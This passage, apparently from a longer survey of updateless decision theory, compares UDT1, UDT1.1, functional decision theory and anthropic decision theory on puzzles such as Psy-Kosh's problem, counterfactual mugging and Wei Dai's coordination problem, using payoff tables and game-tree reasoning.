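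Armstrong extends the theory to agents who aren't identical, which matters because Psy-Kosh's problem involves ten separate people. In one example, some agents value the coupon 5 pence more than others do, and the two kinds can still link their decisions except within a narrow range of prices. When agents stand to gain different amounts, they also need to agree on how to divide the gains. Armstrong offers this part of the theory as a useful way to cooperate and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

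### Games in which somebody else decides

The largest amount in Alice's table is the −$270 for the case where the coin lands heads and someone else is the decider. This amount is the main reason "nay" is the better policy, but Alice can rule that case out once she learns her role. Benja Fallenstein, who worked out a simple formal version of UDT, therefore compares Psy-Kosh's problem with Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* puzzle.

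In the counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. When the predictor asks for the money, however, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, and paying would benefit it only if the coin had landed heads.

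Fallenstein calls Psy-Kosh's problem the "probably counterfactual mugging" and gives it more extreme numbers. A million people sit in separate rooms, and a coin has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they all have to choose between H and T. If it lands tails, only one of them, picked at random, has to choose. Humanity survives only if everybody chooses H after heads, or if the one person chooses T after tails.

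Someone who gets the question should be about 99.9% sure of heads, since after tails there was only one chance in a million of being picked. If everyone therefore chooses H, humanity survives one time in a thousand, compared with 999 times in a thousand if everyone has a policy of choosing T. Fallenstein accepts the updated probability as a belief about the coin but argues against using it to calculate expected utility. In nearly all the histories where the coin lands tails, somebody else gets the question. That person reasons the same way and reaches the same answer, so the reasoning still affects what happens there.

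Readers who would refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging may not be persuaded. One commenter on Fallenstein's post objected that an agent may not care about worlds it knows it isn't in. Such an agent would ignore the last two rows of Alice's table and see no loss to weigh against the $210 that "yea" seems to gain. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the problem, not something a decision theory should determine. The ten people, then, should say "nay" if they value the charity's income across all the ways the game could have gone.

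The comparison also fits some agents better than others. In the counterfactual mugging, a causal agent refuses to pay once the coin has landed, since paying costs $100 and brings it nothing. In Psy-Kosh's problem, a causal decider who expects the others to say "nay" gives up nothing by saying "nay", because "yea" has an expected value of only $10. Saying "nay" is a sacrifice only if Alice believes that her answer determines the answers of all the deciders in her game. She then gives up an expected $210 for the charity, given what she knows, because a policy of saying "yea" would lose more in the games where someone else is the only decider.

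## Wei Dai's coordination problem: choosing an action or choosing a policy

Psy-Kosh's deciders do well by all giving the same answer, but Wei Dai's two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each get $10 only if one says A and the other says B.

The obvious solution is for copy 1 to say A and copy 2 to say B. The first version of Wei Dai's decision theory would not produce this solution, so he changed the theory.

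### UDT1 and its tie

Wei Dai set out the theory, now called UDT1, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which can read its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. For each possible Y, S considers the consequences of returning Y on input X, including those for any other program that runs S or something logically equivalent to it. Nobody knows how to work out such consequences in general, so Wei Dai assumed that S has a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to them.

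Tyrrell McAllister turned this into a formula in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let E be a complete history of the world, U(E) its value to the agent, and M(X, Y, E) the probability that the intuition assigns to E if S returns Y on input X.

UDT1: on input X, return the Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Copy 1 has the input "1" and compares A with B. Wei Dai considers two things the intuition might imply about copy 2:

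- If answering A implies that copy 2 also answers A, then by symmetry answering B implies that copy 2 answers B. Both answers are worth nothing.
- If answering A implies that copy 2 answers B, then answering B implies that copy 2 answers A. Both answers are worth $10.

The same thing happens in intermediate cases. If the intuition treats the two letters alike and gives the copies a probability m of matching, each answer is worth 10(1 − m) dollars. Copy 1 is indifferent whatever m is, so it needs a tie-break, such as taking the first letter of the alphabet, and answers A. Copy 2 has the input "2" but reasons the same way and also answers A, so they get nothing.

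### UDT1.1

Wei Dai's repair was to have the agent put its input aside at first. It goes through all the ways of mapping inputs to outputs, finds the best one, and only then looks up its own input. If f is such a mapping and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, then McAllister's formula becomes

UDT1.1: find the f with the highest Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X)

There are four mappings to compare:

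| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

This rule also produces a tie between the two middle rows, but the tie is now between whole plans. If both copies go through the list in the same fixed order and take the first of the best plans, both choose "1 says A, 2 says B". Copy 1 then answers A, and copy 2 answers B. The fixed order matters because if each copy tossed its own coin to choose between the two plans, they would give the same letter half the time.

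One commenter objected that a copy that has seen the 1 can no longer choose what happens on input 2. McAllister replied that the program can store the input unread until it has chosen a mapping. The formula also doesn't require the copy to be ignorant of its input, since X doesn't appear in M(f, E). A copy that knows its number will do the same calculation as the other copy, provided the number has not changed its preferences or its program.

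Wei Dai admitted that he had often described UDT1 as if it already worked this way. He had assumed that if an agent picked the best output for each input, the best overall mapping would follow. In one of his examples from 2009, it does. An agent draws balls from an urn containing five red and five white balls, and before each draw it states a probability of red. Its score is a sum with one term per prediction, so it can choose each prediction separately and still end up with the best function from past draws to predictions. Wei Dai suggested approximating that function by trying out functions at random, which is a search over policies. The copies' payoff in the coordination problem isn't a sum of separate terms, because the value of choosing A on input 1 depends on the answer to input 2.

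### What the number is good for

Each copy knows which one it is, so halvers and thirders have nothing to disagree about here. UDT1 runs into trouble because it treats the number only as evidence. The number gives no reason to prefer either letter, so it has no effect on the answer. In UDT1.1, each copy uses its number to find which line of the common plan to carry out.

If the copies did not know their numbers, they would share one information set, as the driver's two intersections do, and a policy would be a single probability p of saying A. The answers would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. The best policy would be to toss a fair coin, which earns each copy $5 on average. Knowing the numbers is therefore worth another $5 to each copy.

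But knowing them doesn't force the copies to use them. With numbers, a policy consists of two probabilities of saying A, p₁ for copy 1 and p₂ for copy 2, and each copy's expected payoff is

U = 10(p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

If copy 2 tosses a fair coin, copy 1 gets $5 on average whatever it does, and vice versa. Both tossing coins is therefore still stable, though it earns half as much as the best policy. It is action-optimal and also passes Tewolde and colleagues' stricter test, which requires a policy to be best in each information set given what it does in the others. Only a joint change improves it. For example, if copy 1 raises its probability of A by ε and copy 2 lowers its own by ε, the average payoff rises by 20ε².

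UDT1's result, in which both copies say A, is worse and unstable, because a causal agent that expected the other copy to say A would say B.

Some readers of Wei Dai's post responded by solving the puzzle. One explained that pairing A with 1 and B with 2 had come to mind spontaneously, so it would probably occur to the copy too. Wei Dai replied that he hadn't meant the puzzle to be hard. He was asking whether an algorithm could solve it purely by considering the logical connections between its instances' choices, and he thought it couldn't.

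The spontaneous method also works only if the agents think very much alike. McAllister asked what would happen if they had different source code and their labels were a spade and a club. One commenter would have put clubs first, in alphabetical order, and another remarked that spades conventionally come first. If these two played each other, and each said A on getting the suit they put first and B otherwise, they would give the same answer every time.

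### Two button games

Vladimir Slepnev and Abram Demski, who has worked on formalising UDT, disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds. Demski regards choosing a policy as a way of choosing among equilibria. The best policy for agents with shared preferences is always an equilibrium, and UDT1.1 keeps them from ending up in a worse one. Slepnev thinks choosing a policy and choosing among equilibria are separate matters, and he invented two games to show it.

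In both games Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. In the first, they both win $100 if both press 1, $200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Two equilibria guarantee that they match, and the one where both press 2 is better. Slepnev says UDT1 can handle this game. Alice and Bob have the same input, so if they run the same algorithm, its output on that input determines what both of them do. Pressing 2 is then worth $200 and pressing 1 is worth $100.

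In the second game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the players don't have to choose among equilibria. Slepnev says that UDT1 still fails here. He means a strict version that looks for a proof that if everyone with its input takes some action, the payoff will be a particular amount. This version considers only one input at a time, so a player told to press button 1 can't prove that obeying wins $500, since the other player may have a different instruction. UDT1.1 can prove that the mapping "press whatever they tell you to press" wins $500.

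Demski was puzzled by this, because obeying looks better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. In fact, obeying is at least as good even then. Let r be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and s the probability that the other obeys if this one doesn't. Obeying is worth 100 + 400r and disobeying is worth 100s. Since s can't exceed 1, obeying is never worse, and the two are equal only if the players are certain to do opposite things. An ordinary causal agent would obey. So the second game shows a weakness of a UDT1 that acts only on proofs of exact payoffs, but not of one that uses probabilities.

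Slepnev also described a variant of Wei Dai's problem in which both copies prefer one of the two good outcomes, and said UDT1 still couldn't solve it. Whether that is true again depends on the version of UDT1. Suppose each copy gets $12 if copy 1 says A and copy 2 says B, and $10 the other way round. If m is the probability that the copies say the same letter, copy 1 values A at 12(1 − m) and B at 10(1 − m), so it says A. Copy 2 says B for the same reason. The tie is broken because the payoffs now depend on which copy says which letter. Only a copy that is certain of a match, as identical copies might well be, still sees a tie, because both options are then worth nothing.

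A UDT1 that uses probabilities can still go wrong in a case that combines both issues. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice after the other result. If it treats that other choice as fixed, and is more than two-thirds sure that the choice would have been $10, it will choose $10 now. Choosing $10 after both results is stable, and UDT1 may settle on it, depending on its prior beliefs. UDT1.1 compares all four mappings from results to choices and picks the one that chooses $20 after either result.

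So Slepnev is right that input-dependent policies and the choice among equilibria are separate issues, but searching over whole policies handles both. Demski also has a point about the first button game. UDT1 gets the $200 because the problem is defined so that the players' choices are linked, but nothing in UDT1 guarantees that the agent will believe in such links when they would help. Slepnev granted that the line between UDT1 and UDT1.1 may blur once the theory uses probabilities instead of proofs, and that nobody can tell how much without a formal account of mathematical intuition.

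### Can a better intuition rescue UDT1?

McAllister argued that UDT1 had no bug, because its formula leaves M open. Suppose that the intuition links outputs to histories as follows:

| Copy and output | History the intuition predicts | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 says A | 1 says A, 2 says B | $10 |
| Copy 1 says B | Both say B | $0 |
| Copy 2 says A | Both say A | $0 |
| Copy 2 says B | 1 says A, 2 says B | $10 |

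Copy 1 then says A, copy 2 says B, and they get the money. McAllister is right as a matter of definition, because a UDT1 agent with this intuition exists and never compares whole mappings.

Vladimir Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had decided what the copies should do and then chosen an intuition that predicts it. The same method could produce a UDT1 agent that does the worst possible thing in any problem.

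McAllister answered with three conditions on the intuition M that don't specify the right answer. M must predict with certainty what follows from each output. It must correctly predict the payoff the agent actually receives. It must also be "counterfactually accurate", meaning that if someone changed a single output, the result would be the one M had predicted for the new output. McAllister checked every case and found that the only intuitions that meet all three conditions are ones that make the agent win.

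Changing one copy's output by hand leaves the other copy's answer unchanged. An intuition that meets the three conditions therefore has each copy correctly predict the other's actual answer, hold it fixed, and choose the best reply, as a causal agent with accurate expectations would. The only pairs of definite answers that are best replies to each other are A with B and B with A.

Every such pair happens to win in this problem, but such pairs don't always win in other games. Suppose the players in Slepnev's first button game are numbered, and each is certain that the other will press button 1. Each compares $100 with nothing and presses button 1. All three of McAllister's conditions hold, but the players miss the $200. McAllister hadn't expected the conditions to work for every game.

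Nesov also objected to assuming that the intuition would be certain. A builder can't choose what it will conclude in one particular game, because it is supposed to be a general method for estimating logical consequences. Nothing in Wei Dai's problem lets it work out which copy says A, so it should be uncertain. Nesov allowed that it might lean slightly one way, and that this might be enough. A slight lean is enough if, for example, both copies give "1 says A" and "2 says B" a probability of 51% each and hold the other's answer fixed. Copy 1 then values A at $5.10 and B at $4.90, so it says A, and by the same reasoning copy 2 says B. But the lean has to be the same in both copies and favor different answers for copies 1 and 2, and UDT1 doesn't specify where it would come from.

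UDT1.1 also depends on the intuition, but barely uses it in this problem. A mapping fixes both copies' answers, so the payoff follows from the rules of the game. The agent only needs to know that the other copy runs the same program.

UDT1 could also solve the problem if it had more options. One reader suggested that the copies might decide to run UDT1.1. If each copy can output A, B, "toss a coin" or "switch to UDT1.1", and is sure that the other will choose the same output, then choosing either letter earns nothing, tossing a coin earns $5 on average and switching earns $10. Switching works because UDT1.1 gives different letters to copies with different numbers. Wei Dai had proposed something similar on a mailing list under the name UDT2, in which the agent chooses a program to turn into.

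Wei Dai offered his repair only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. He also described a harder case in which, if the two agents give different answers, the one that says B gets $5 and the one that says A gets $4, and each cares only about its own money. No single mapping is then best for both. He suspected that such agents would need an explicit rule for merging their preferences, since logical connections between choices had not been enough to coordinate even two copies that wanted the same thing.

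### Did later theories go back to UDT1?

Slepnev complained that two later theories, Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT), "mystifyingly" dropped the idea of optimising the whole mapping and returned to UDT1. The definitions in the papers only partly support this complaint.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the agent ask what would happen if its decision function gave a different output. Whatever depends on that output changes with it, including other people's predictions of it, and everything else stays fixed. The paper's equation is

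FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for the observation and V for the payoff. The "do" means that the agent sets the output to a and traces the effects through the graph. The observation only determines which output the agent sets. As in UDT1, the agent doesn't condition on it.

This equation does no better than UDT1 on Wei Dai's problem. Copy 1 sets the function's output for the observation "1", but copy 2's answer is the output for "2", which is a different node in the graph. If the graph doesn't connect the two nodes, and copy 1 thinks both answers from copy 2 are equally likely, A and B each have an expected value of $5. Whoever builds the graph has to decide whether and how to connect them, but *Functional Decision Theory* takes the graph as given and calls how to construct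 it perhaps the largest open problem in the field.

But a footnote in the same paper says that in the preferred version of FDT the agent chooses among policies instead of actions, and that this makes a difference in certain dilemmas with several agents, though not in any the paper discusses. So Slepnev is right about the printed equation but not about the preferred version. An earlier paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, has a section headed "Policy Selection", which it introduces as one of two ideas leading to a better theory. It seems a pity that the best-known presentation of FDT leaves the idea in a footnote.

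Armstrong's case is less clear. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), an agent chooses the best action given a self-confirming linking, one that comes true if the agents believe it. The natural linking for Wei Dai's problem is "we will answer differently". Copies that believe it expect $10 from either letter, break the tie the same way, and both say A, which makes the linking false, as in Wei Dai's argument against UDT1.

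However, the definition allows any restriction on joint decisions, including "copy 1 says A and copy 2 says B". Copies that believe this will make it true and get paid. A linking can therefore be a complete policy, and an agent that searches for linkings can find the solution. But as in Psy-Kosh's problem, the definition doesn't specify which linking to adopt. "Copy 1 says B and copy 2 says A" works equally well, and copies that believe "both say A" will also make it true but get nothing. Solving Wei Dai's problem would require a further rule that agents take the best linking and break ties in a fixed order, which amounts to UDT1.1.

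### The price of searching every policy

Two inputs and two answers give four mappings. The number grows alarmingly with anything larger. Diffractor, who wrote a series of LessWrong posts in 2024 on a cheaper version called UDT1.01, considers an agent that gets an observation and takes an action at each of n steps. A policy has to specify an action for every sequence of fewer than n observations. With two possible observations and two actions:

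| Steps (n) | Situations to plan for | Policies | Actions UDT1 compares in one situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion | 2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 2 |

The growth is doubly exponential in n. (The hardness results of Tewolde and colleagues are relative to the size of the decision tree, which itself already grows exponentially with n.)

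An agent with perfect recall in an ordinary environment can avoid listing every policy by working backwards from the last step. That method fails if the environment can respond to what the agent *would* do in other situations, as a predictor can. Diffractor gives the extreme case of an environment that rewards one exact policy and punishes every other. A failed attempt then doesn't indicate which policy to try next, so no search method can do much better than checking them all.

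The agent also needs to know how the environment responds to each policy. For five steps, a complete description takes roughly 270 billion numbers by Diffractor's formula. Diffractor argues that UDT1.1 seems to need no learning only because the problem statement already contains all this information.

Further progress therefore requires assumptions about the environment. Diffractor's main assumption is that an action in one situation affects the chances of each observation by an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Describing an environment over five steps then takes about 4,000 numbers. The assumption also lets us measure how much an action in one situation influences what happens in another. This measure is relevant to the worry that an agent which fixes its policy at the start will stay bound by choices it made when it knew very little. As a rough guide, an agent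 should attend mostly to its current situation if the probability of that situation is larger than the influence its action has on how things started.

Even under this assumption, choosing one action at a time can miss the best policy. In Diffractor's "Surprise Game", the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It wins 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected payoff is

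0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 9/16. As with the driver, the agent's policy enters the sum twice, which produces the squared term.

A UDT1.01 agent has beliefs about its own policy, including what it would do in other situations. It works out which action would raise the expected payoff most if it took that action slightly more often, and takes that action instead of searching for the best policy directly. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks p is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks p is above. If its beliefs about itself are reasonably accurate, they will settle around 1/4, and its choices will look random to it.

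This is hill-climbing, and Diffractor accepts that it may stop at a local peak but hopes this will be rare when there are very many situations to vary. For Wei Dai's copies, the slope of the payoff in p₁ is 10(1 − 2p₂), so copy 1 should say A if copy 2 probably won't. If the copies expect copy 1 and copy 2 to behave even slightly differently, each step increases the difference, and they end up with a plan that pays. But if they expect the same behavior from both, the rule gives both the same letter, and they fail as they do under UDT1.

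Slepnev's first button game, with numbered players, shows the other weakness. A player gains by pressing button 2 more often only if the other player presses it with probability above 1/3. If both players start out expecting a lower probability from each other, they will settle on button 1 and win $100 each. Players using UDT1.1 would have compared four mappings and reached the $200 outcome.

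## Treating all instances as one player with one policy

UDT1.1 picks a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, which game theorists would call a policy. They already had a standard way to define the best policy, and in 2014 Vladimir Slepnev used it to turn UDT into three steps. The first is to put the decision points of all the instances into one tree, as if a single player made every choice. The second is to group the points that the instances can't tell apart. The third is to choose the policy with the highest ex ante payoff, letting the player randomise independently at each point.

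The driver's problem already has this form. Its two decision points share one information set, and the ex ante payoff, 4p − 3p², is maximized at p = 2/3. Slepnev found it strange that anyone disputes this.

The tree for Psy-Kosh's problem is harder to build. The first chance node is the coin flip. A second picks the one decider after heads, or the one person left out after tails. The tree then has one answer after heads and nine in a row after tails. The deciders answer separately, but a tree needs an order, so we can order them alphabetically. Bob can't hear Alice, so his decision points after her "yea" and after her "nay" go into the same information set. The finished tree has 5,120 decision points and 5,140 leaves, and only 40 of the leaves pay anything.

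If each person knows their own name, the points fall into ten information sets, one per person. No path meets the same set twice, so there is no absentmindedness. Tewolde and colleagues note that this holds for team games in general. By Isbell's result the player can't gain by randomising, and the value of a deterministic policy depends only on how many of the ten would say "yea":

| People who would say "yea" | Average after heads | Average after tails | Ex ante payoff |
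|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| 1 | $640 | $70 | $355 |
| 5 | $400 | $0 | $200 |
| 9 | $160 | $100 | $130 |
| 10 | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |

The tree for Wei Dai's problem has three decision points, one for copy 1 and one for copy 2 after each of copy 1's possible answers. Copy 2 doesn't see copy 1's answer, so its two points form one information set, and copy 1's point forms another. The two best policies are "1 says A, 2 says B" and the reverse, each worth $10. Slepnev was pleased that the tree gave this result without a special rule for optimising the whole mapping. However, the tree doesn't determine how two copies in separate rooms should break the tie between these policies, so they still need something like the fixed order in UDT1.1.

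### No probability of being here

These answers come from adding up the payoffs at the leaves of the decision tree, counting each leaf once and weighting it by the probability of the whole path to it. The driver's calculation doesn't use his credence that he is at the first intersection, which is 1/(1 + p) for thirders and 1 − p/2 for halvers. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the calculation uses the odds of the coin and of the draw, but not Alice's updated probability of 90%. Halvers and thirders therefore get the same policy.

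In the discussion of his 2009 post on the driver, Wei Dai said that UDT gives the right decisions but doesn't use the probability of being at a given intersection, so it isn't very satisfying as an account of belief. He wanted a procedure that made good decisions and also explained what the driver should believe.

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) offers a way to recover the driver's beliefs about which intersection he is at once the policy is fixed. Suppose he sees a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at every intersection he visits. He can then compare the probability that he would see this number at the first intersection with the probability that he would see it at the second. The number is equally likely to come up at any visit, but he reaches the second intersection only with probability p, so the odds that he is at the first rather than the second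 are 1 to p, which is the thirder answer.

AlephNeil admitted that other recipes are possible. One could draw a trip at random and then draw a visit within it, which gives halving. What favours the first recipe is a scoring rule. If the driver states a probability x of being at the first intersection, and pays a penalty of −log x there and −log(1 − x) at the second, his average total penalty is

−log x − p log(1 − x)

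which is smallest at x = 1/(1 + p). But if the penalty is the average over the visits in a trip instead of the total, the best answer is 1 − p/2. So this doesn't settle the dispute between thirders and halvers, any more than the bets on Beauty did. It does show that a driver who follows UDT can have beliefs about his location. He works them out after choosing the policy and doesn't need them to choose it.

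The trees also show how much the instances lose by what they don't know. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) considers two ways of refining a player's information sets, one that gives the player perfect recall and one that gives perfect information. Applied to the three problems, these yield:

| Problem | Best policy as posed | With perfect recall | With perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
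| Driver | 4/3 | 4 | 4 |
| Psy-Kosh's ten people | $700 | $805 | $850 |
| Wei Dai's copies | $10 | $10 | $10 |

For the ten people, perfect recall means each decider hears the earlier answers. Alice, who is first alphabetically, can then say "yea" whenever she is a decider. Anyone else who hears no earlier answer can say "nay", and the rest can repeat what they hear. This policy averages $640 after heads and $970 after tails, or $805 overall, and seeing the coin would add another $45. Only the copies in Wei Dai's problem lose nothing by being separated, because their best policy already earns the maximum.

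### The same theory without a tree

Benja Fallenstein had just before proposed a simplified UDT that Slepnev considered equivalent to his own. It has a set of possible worlds with prior probabilities P(w), a set of situations in which the agent might have to choose, and an outcome o(w, π) for every world w and every policy π. The agent picks the policy with the highest

Σ P(w) × utility of o(w, π)

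The description of the world, w, includes the outcome of every chance event from the start. Even if somebody tosses a coin only after the agent has acted, w already includes how it would land.

In Fallenstein's version of Psy-Kosh's problem, with a million people and a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand, let n be the number of people who would answer T. If n is 0, humanity survives with probability 0.001. Otherwise it survives with probability 0.999 × n/1,000,000, which is highest when everyone answers T. If one person switches to T while the rest stay with H, the chance of survival drops from one in a thousand to about one in a million. At least 1,002 people must answer T for the chance of survival to be higher than when everyone answers H.

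In Fallenstein's approach, the outcome in a world can depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises there, so predictors can be handled directly. Slepnev's tree needs a decision point for the predictor's simulation of the player. AlephNeil had used the same device, arguing that a predictor's node that depends on the player's policy is equivalent to one of the player's nodes in the same information set.

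This leads to an unexpected kinship. In a puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a motorist finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only on predicting that the traveller will pay on reaching town. With AlephNeil's numbers, staying in the desert is worth 0, a free ride 10 and a paid ride 9. Let p be the traveller's probability of paying, and suppose that the motorist stops with that same probability. The ex ante payoff is

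p × [9p + 10(1 − p)]

The driver's expected payoff is p × [1p + 4(1 − p)], where p is the probability of continuing at each intersection. The traveller's decision tree has the same structure as the driver's. The traveller should always pay only because a payoff of 9 is so close to one of 10, just as the driver should always continue if the motel is nearly as good as home.

Not everyone counts a simulation as one of the player's own decision points. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a case where doing so seems natural. Developers test an AI agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent later has to act without knowing what it did in the test. If the agent can't tell the test from deployment, its decision points in both belong in one information set.

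### Where the randomness comes from

In Fallenstein's formula, a policy assigns one action to each situation. The driver faces only one situation, so he must either always continue or always exit. To continue with probability 2/3, he needs an input that varies between intersections. Wei Dai's 2009 program for the driver gives the decision algorithm a random string at each intersection, and the best mapping to actions returns "exit" for a third of the strings. A driver with a die could do the same by exiting on a 1 or a 2.

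Scott Garrabrant, another writer on decision theory, challenged Slepnev on this. If strategies are mixed, as game theorists often assume, the driver cannot achieve p = 2/3. Garrabrant suggested a test in which someone is copied, both copies are put in identical rooms, and they are paid only if one says A and the other says B. They win half the time if they can randomise independently, but always lose if they are deterministic. Garrabrant thought it was an empirical question which kind of agent a person is.

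Slepnev answered that it seems reasonable to let the driver toss a coin whenever he faces a choice. Garrabrant accepted this for the driver, because two points in one information set need only look alike to the agent, so the coin can land differently at each. But the tree should then include the coin toss as an extra action that leads to a chance node. A randomising agent is a deterministic agent with a fair coin that it can toss as often as it likes without penalty. The driver can use such a coin to exit with probability 1/3. He tosses it twice, exits on two heads, continues on one head and one tail, and repeats the procedure on two tails.

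Some agents have no such coin. In Garrabrant's example, a predictor simulates a deterministic program and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes the program won't choose, so the program can't win without an outside source of randomness. This seems more a reason for the modeller to state the agent's options than an objection to the recipe. Once the modeller does so, the recipe gives an answer even for the driver without a coin, who has no action-optimal policy.

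### One utility function and one grouping

Each leaf in the tree has a single payoff, so all the instances must want the same thing. Suppose someone is about to be copied, and copy 1 will be able to give up $1 so that copy 2 gets $3. Before the copying, a person who cares equally about both copies wants copy 1 to pay, but afterwards a selfish copy 1 doesn't want to. The payoff can include copy 1's money and copy 2's money, even with different weights, but it can't include "my money", because whose money that is depends on the decision point.

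Wei Dai put this first in his 2023 list of open problems. Values that refer to oneself, which he calls indexical, don't survive reflection, since an agent that could rewrite itself before the copying would remove them. UDT avoids this by assuming that the agent has no such values. But people seem to have them, and Wei Dai doesn't know what should replace them. He wrote that he was no longer sure whether UDT was on the right track.

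One could try to save updating by building it into the utility function, giving the same constant value to every outcome the present decider doesn't experience. Fallenstein conceded that this reproduces the choices of someone who updates, but found it suspect. If a choice determines whether the decider exists, the constant affects which choice is best, and nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to that constant.

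The modeller also has to group the decision points correctly, and different groupings can lead to different policies. In Psy-Kosh's problem it makes no difference whether the deciders form ten information sets or one, since "nay" is best either way. It does matter in Neal's marble game with the reversed payoffs, where the group gains $52 if it bets on the mostly red bucket and loses $12 if it bets on the mostly green one. If everyone with a green marble is in one information set, the best policy is to accept with probability 0.9553, for an average of $21.09. If people can use their names, they can appoint one member who always refuses on drawing green. That member draws red nine times in ten from the mostly red bucket and one time in ten from the other, so the group averages

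0.5 × (0.9 × 52 − 0.1 × 12) = $22.80

The recipe doesn't determine which of these trees is right, so the modeller has to know whether the players can tell themselves apart and whether they will act on the difference. Rapsch finds no contradiction in the driver's story itself, but describes a more basic worry, that the story might tempt a theorist to deny either that absentmindedness fits classical decision theory or that trees can represent every decision problem.

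### Opposed interests and unfinished calculations

If two players want different things, as in the prisoner's dilemma, there is no single payoff to maximise. Players with shared payoffs have no reason to cheat, but a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma needs some assurance about how the other one reasons. Slepnev was content to leave the prisoner's dilemma out, and doubted that decision theory could ever supply a general solution.

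When a team with one shared goal faces an opponent, the two may have no stable pair of policies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a footballer who picks a side for a penalty before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before the kick. The shot works only if the two picks match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will cover it. If she randomises evenly both times, her picks differ half the time, and she would do better to settle on one side. Tossing one coin beforehand and remembering the result would solve this, but the paper rules that out because it counts as a form of memory.

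In a related puzzle from Wei Dai's list, a tenth of a population are CDT agents, the rest follow UDT, and nobody can tell them apart. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier for the twins. The UDT agents cooperate, since they would get only 2 each if they all defected. They average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while the CDT agents average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, so a CDT agent would not want to switch to UDT.

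The other boundary is uncertainty about facts that a calculation would settle. In Newcomb's problem, as described in *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010), a nearly perfect predictor puts a million dollars in a box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to also take a second box, which holds a thousand. Suppose the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what she predicted. Once it has done so, it seems to gain a thousand by taking both boxes, but a predictor who foresees this will leave the first box empty.

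Slepnev said that his model can't represent this problem. A chance node would assign probabilities to something the agent can calculate. Using a decision node would mean assuming that the predictor runs the agent's program, which she lacks the power to do. A milder version of the same difficulty arises if the counterfactual mugging uses a digit of pi as its coin. Before the calculation, the two values of the digit look like two branches, but afterwards one of them turns out to have been impossible. Slepnev thought that paying was probably still right, but that the tree didn't contain enough detail to show it.

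### Following the plan alone

Within those boundaries, should a single instance follow the best policy? Piccione and Rubinstein thought commitment to it was plainly the norm. In 2018 Slepnev added an argument that doesn't depend on commitment or on links between minds. If everyone has the same payoff, the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by departing from it alone. Any such gain would raise the joint payoff, so the policy wouldn't have been the best. Each player can therefore follow it as an individually rational choice, whatever they learn along the way.

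Slepnev valued this because earlier versions of UDT required an agent to prove things about other agents' reasoning, which no human can do. His rule was to follow the simplest equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected payoff. The simplicity condition is meant to break ties like the one Wei Dai's copies face, but it works only if the players agree on what is simple.

A commenter replied that the rule fails if the others have already settled on something else. If they are all set on "yea", Alice's "nay" is worth $70 and her "yea" $910. Slepnev agreed that he had shown only that a player is justified in assuming that the others follow the plan, and admitted that he kept changing his mind about the idea. How confident must Alice be? Let s be her probability that the others are all set on "yea", and suppose that otherwise they will all say "nay". Then

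- "yea" is worth 10 + 900s
- "nay" is worth 700 − 630s

and "nay" is better as long as s is below about 45%.

This is a good objection to treating the ten people as one player, but not to judging policies by their prior payoff. If the other nine are fixed on "yea", Alice is the only player and the others are part of her environment, much as AlephNeil treats other players as robots. Her prior payoff is then $550 for the policy "yea" and $130 for "nay", as the last two rows of the first table show. The prior calculation and the one she makes as a decider therefore both favor "yea".

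The equilibrium argument alone would also support a bad equilibrium, which is why Slepnev specified the best one. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) examines what happens when a forgetful player gets its memory back. This can hurt a player who settles for any stable policy, but not one who always uses the best policy, since that player can ignore what it remembers. Suppose that going left twice yields 1, going right and then left yields a tiny amount, and everything else yields nothing. With forgetting, the only stable policy is to go left twice. With memory, it is also stable to go right and then left, while planning to go right second if the first move had been left. Under that plan, going left first would yield nothing, so the player goes right and never reaches the point where it would have reason to change the plan.

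### Why should an earlier plan count?

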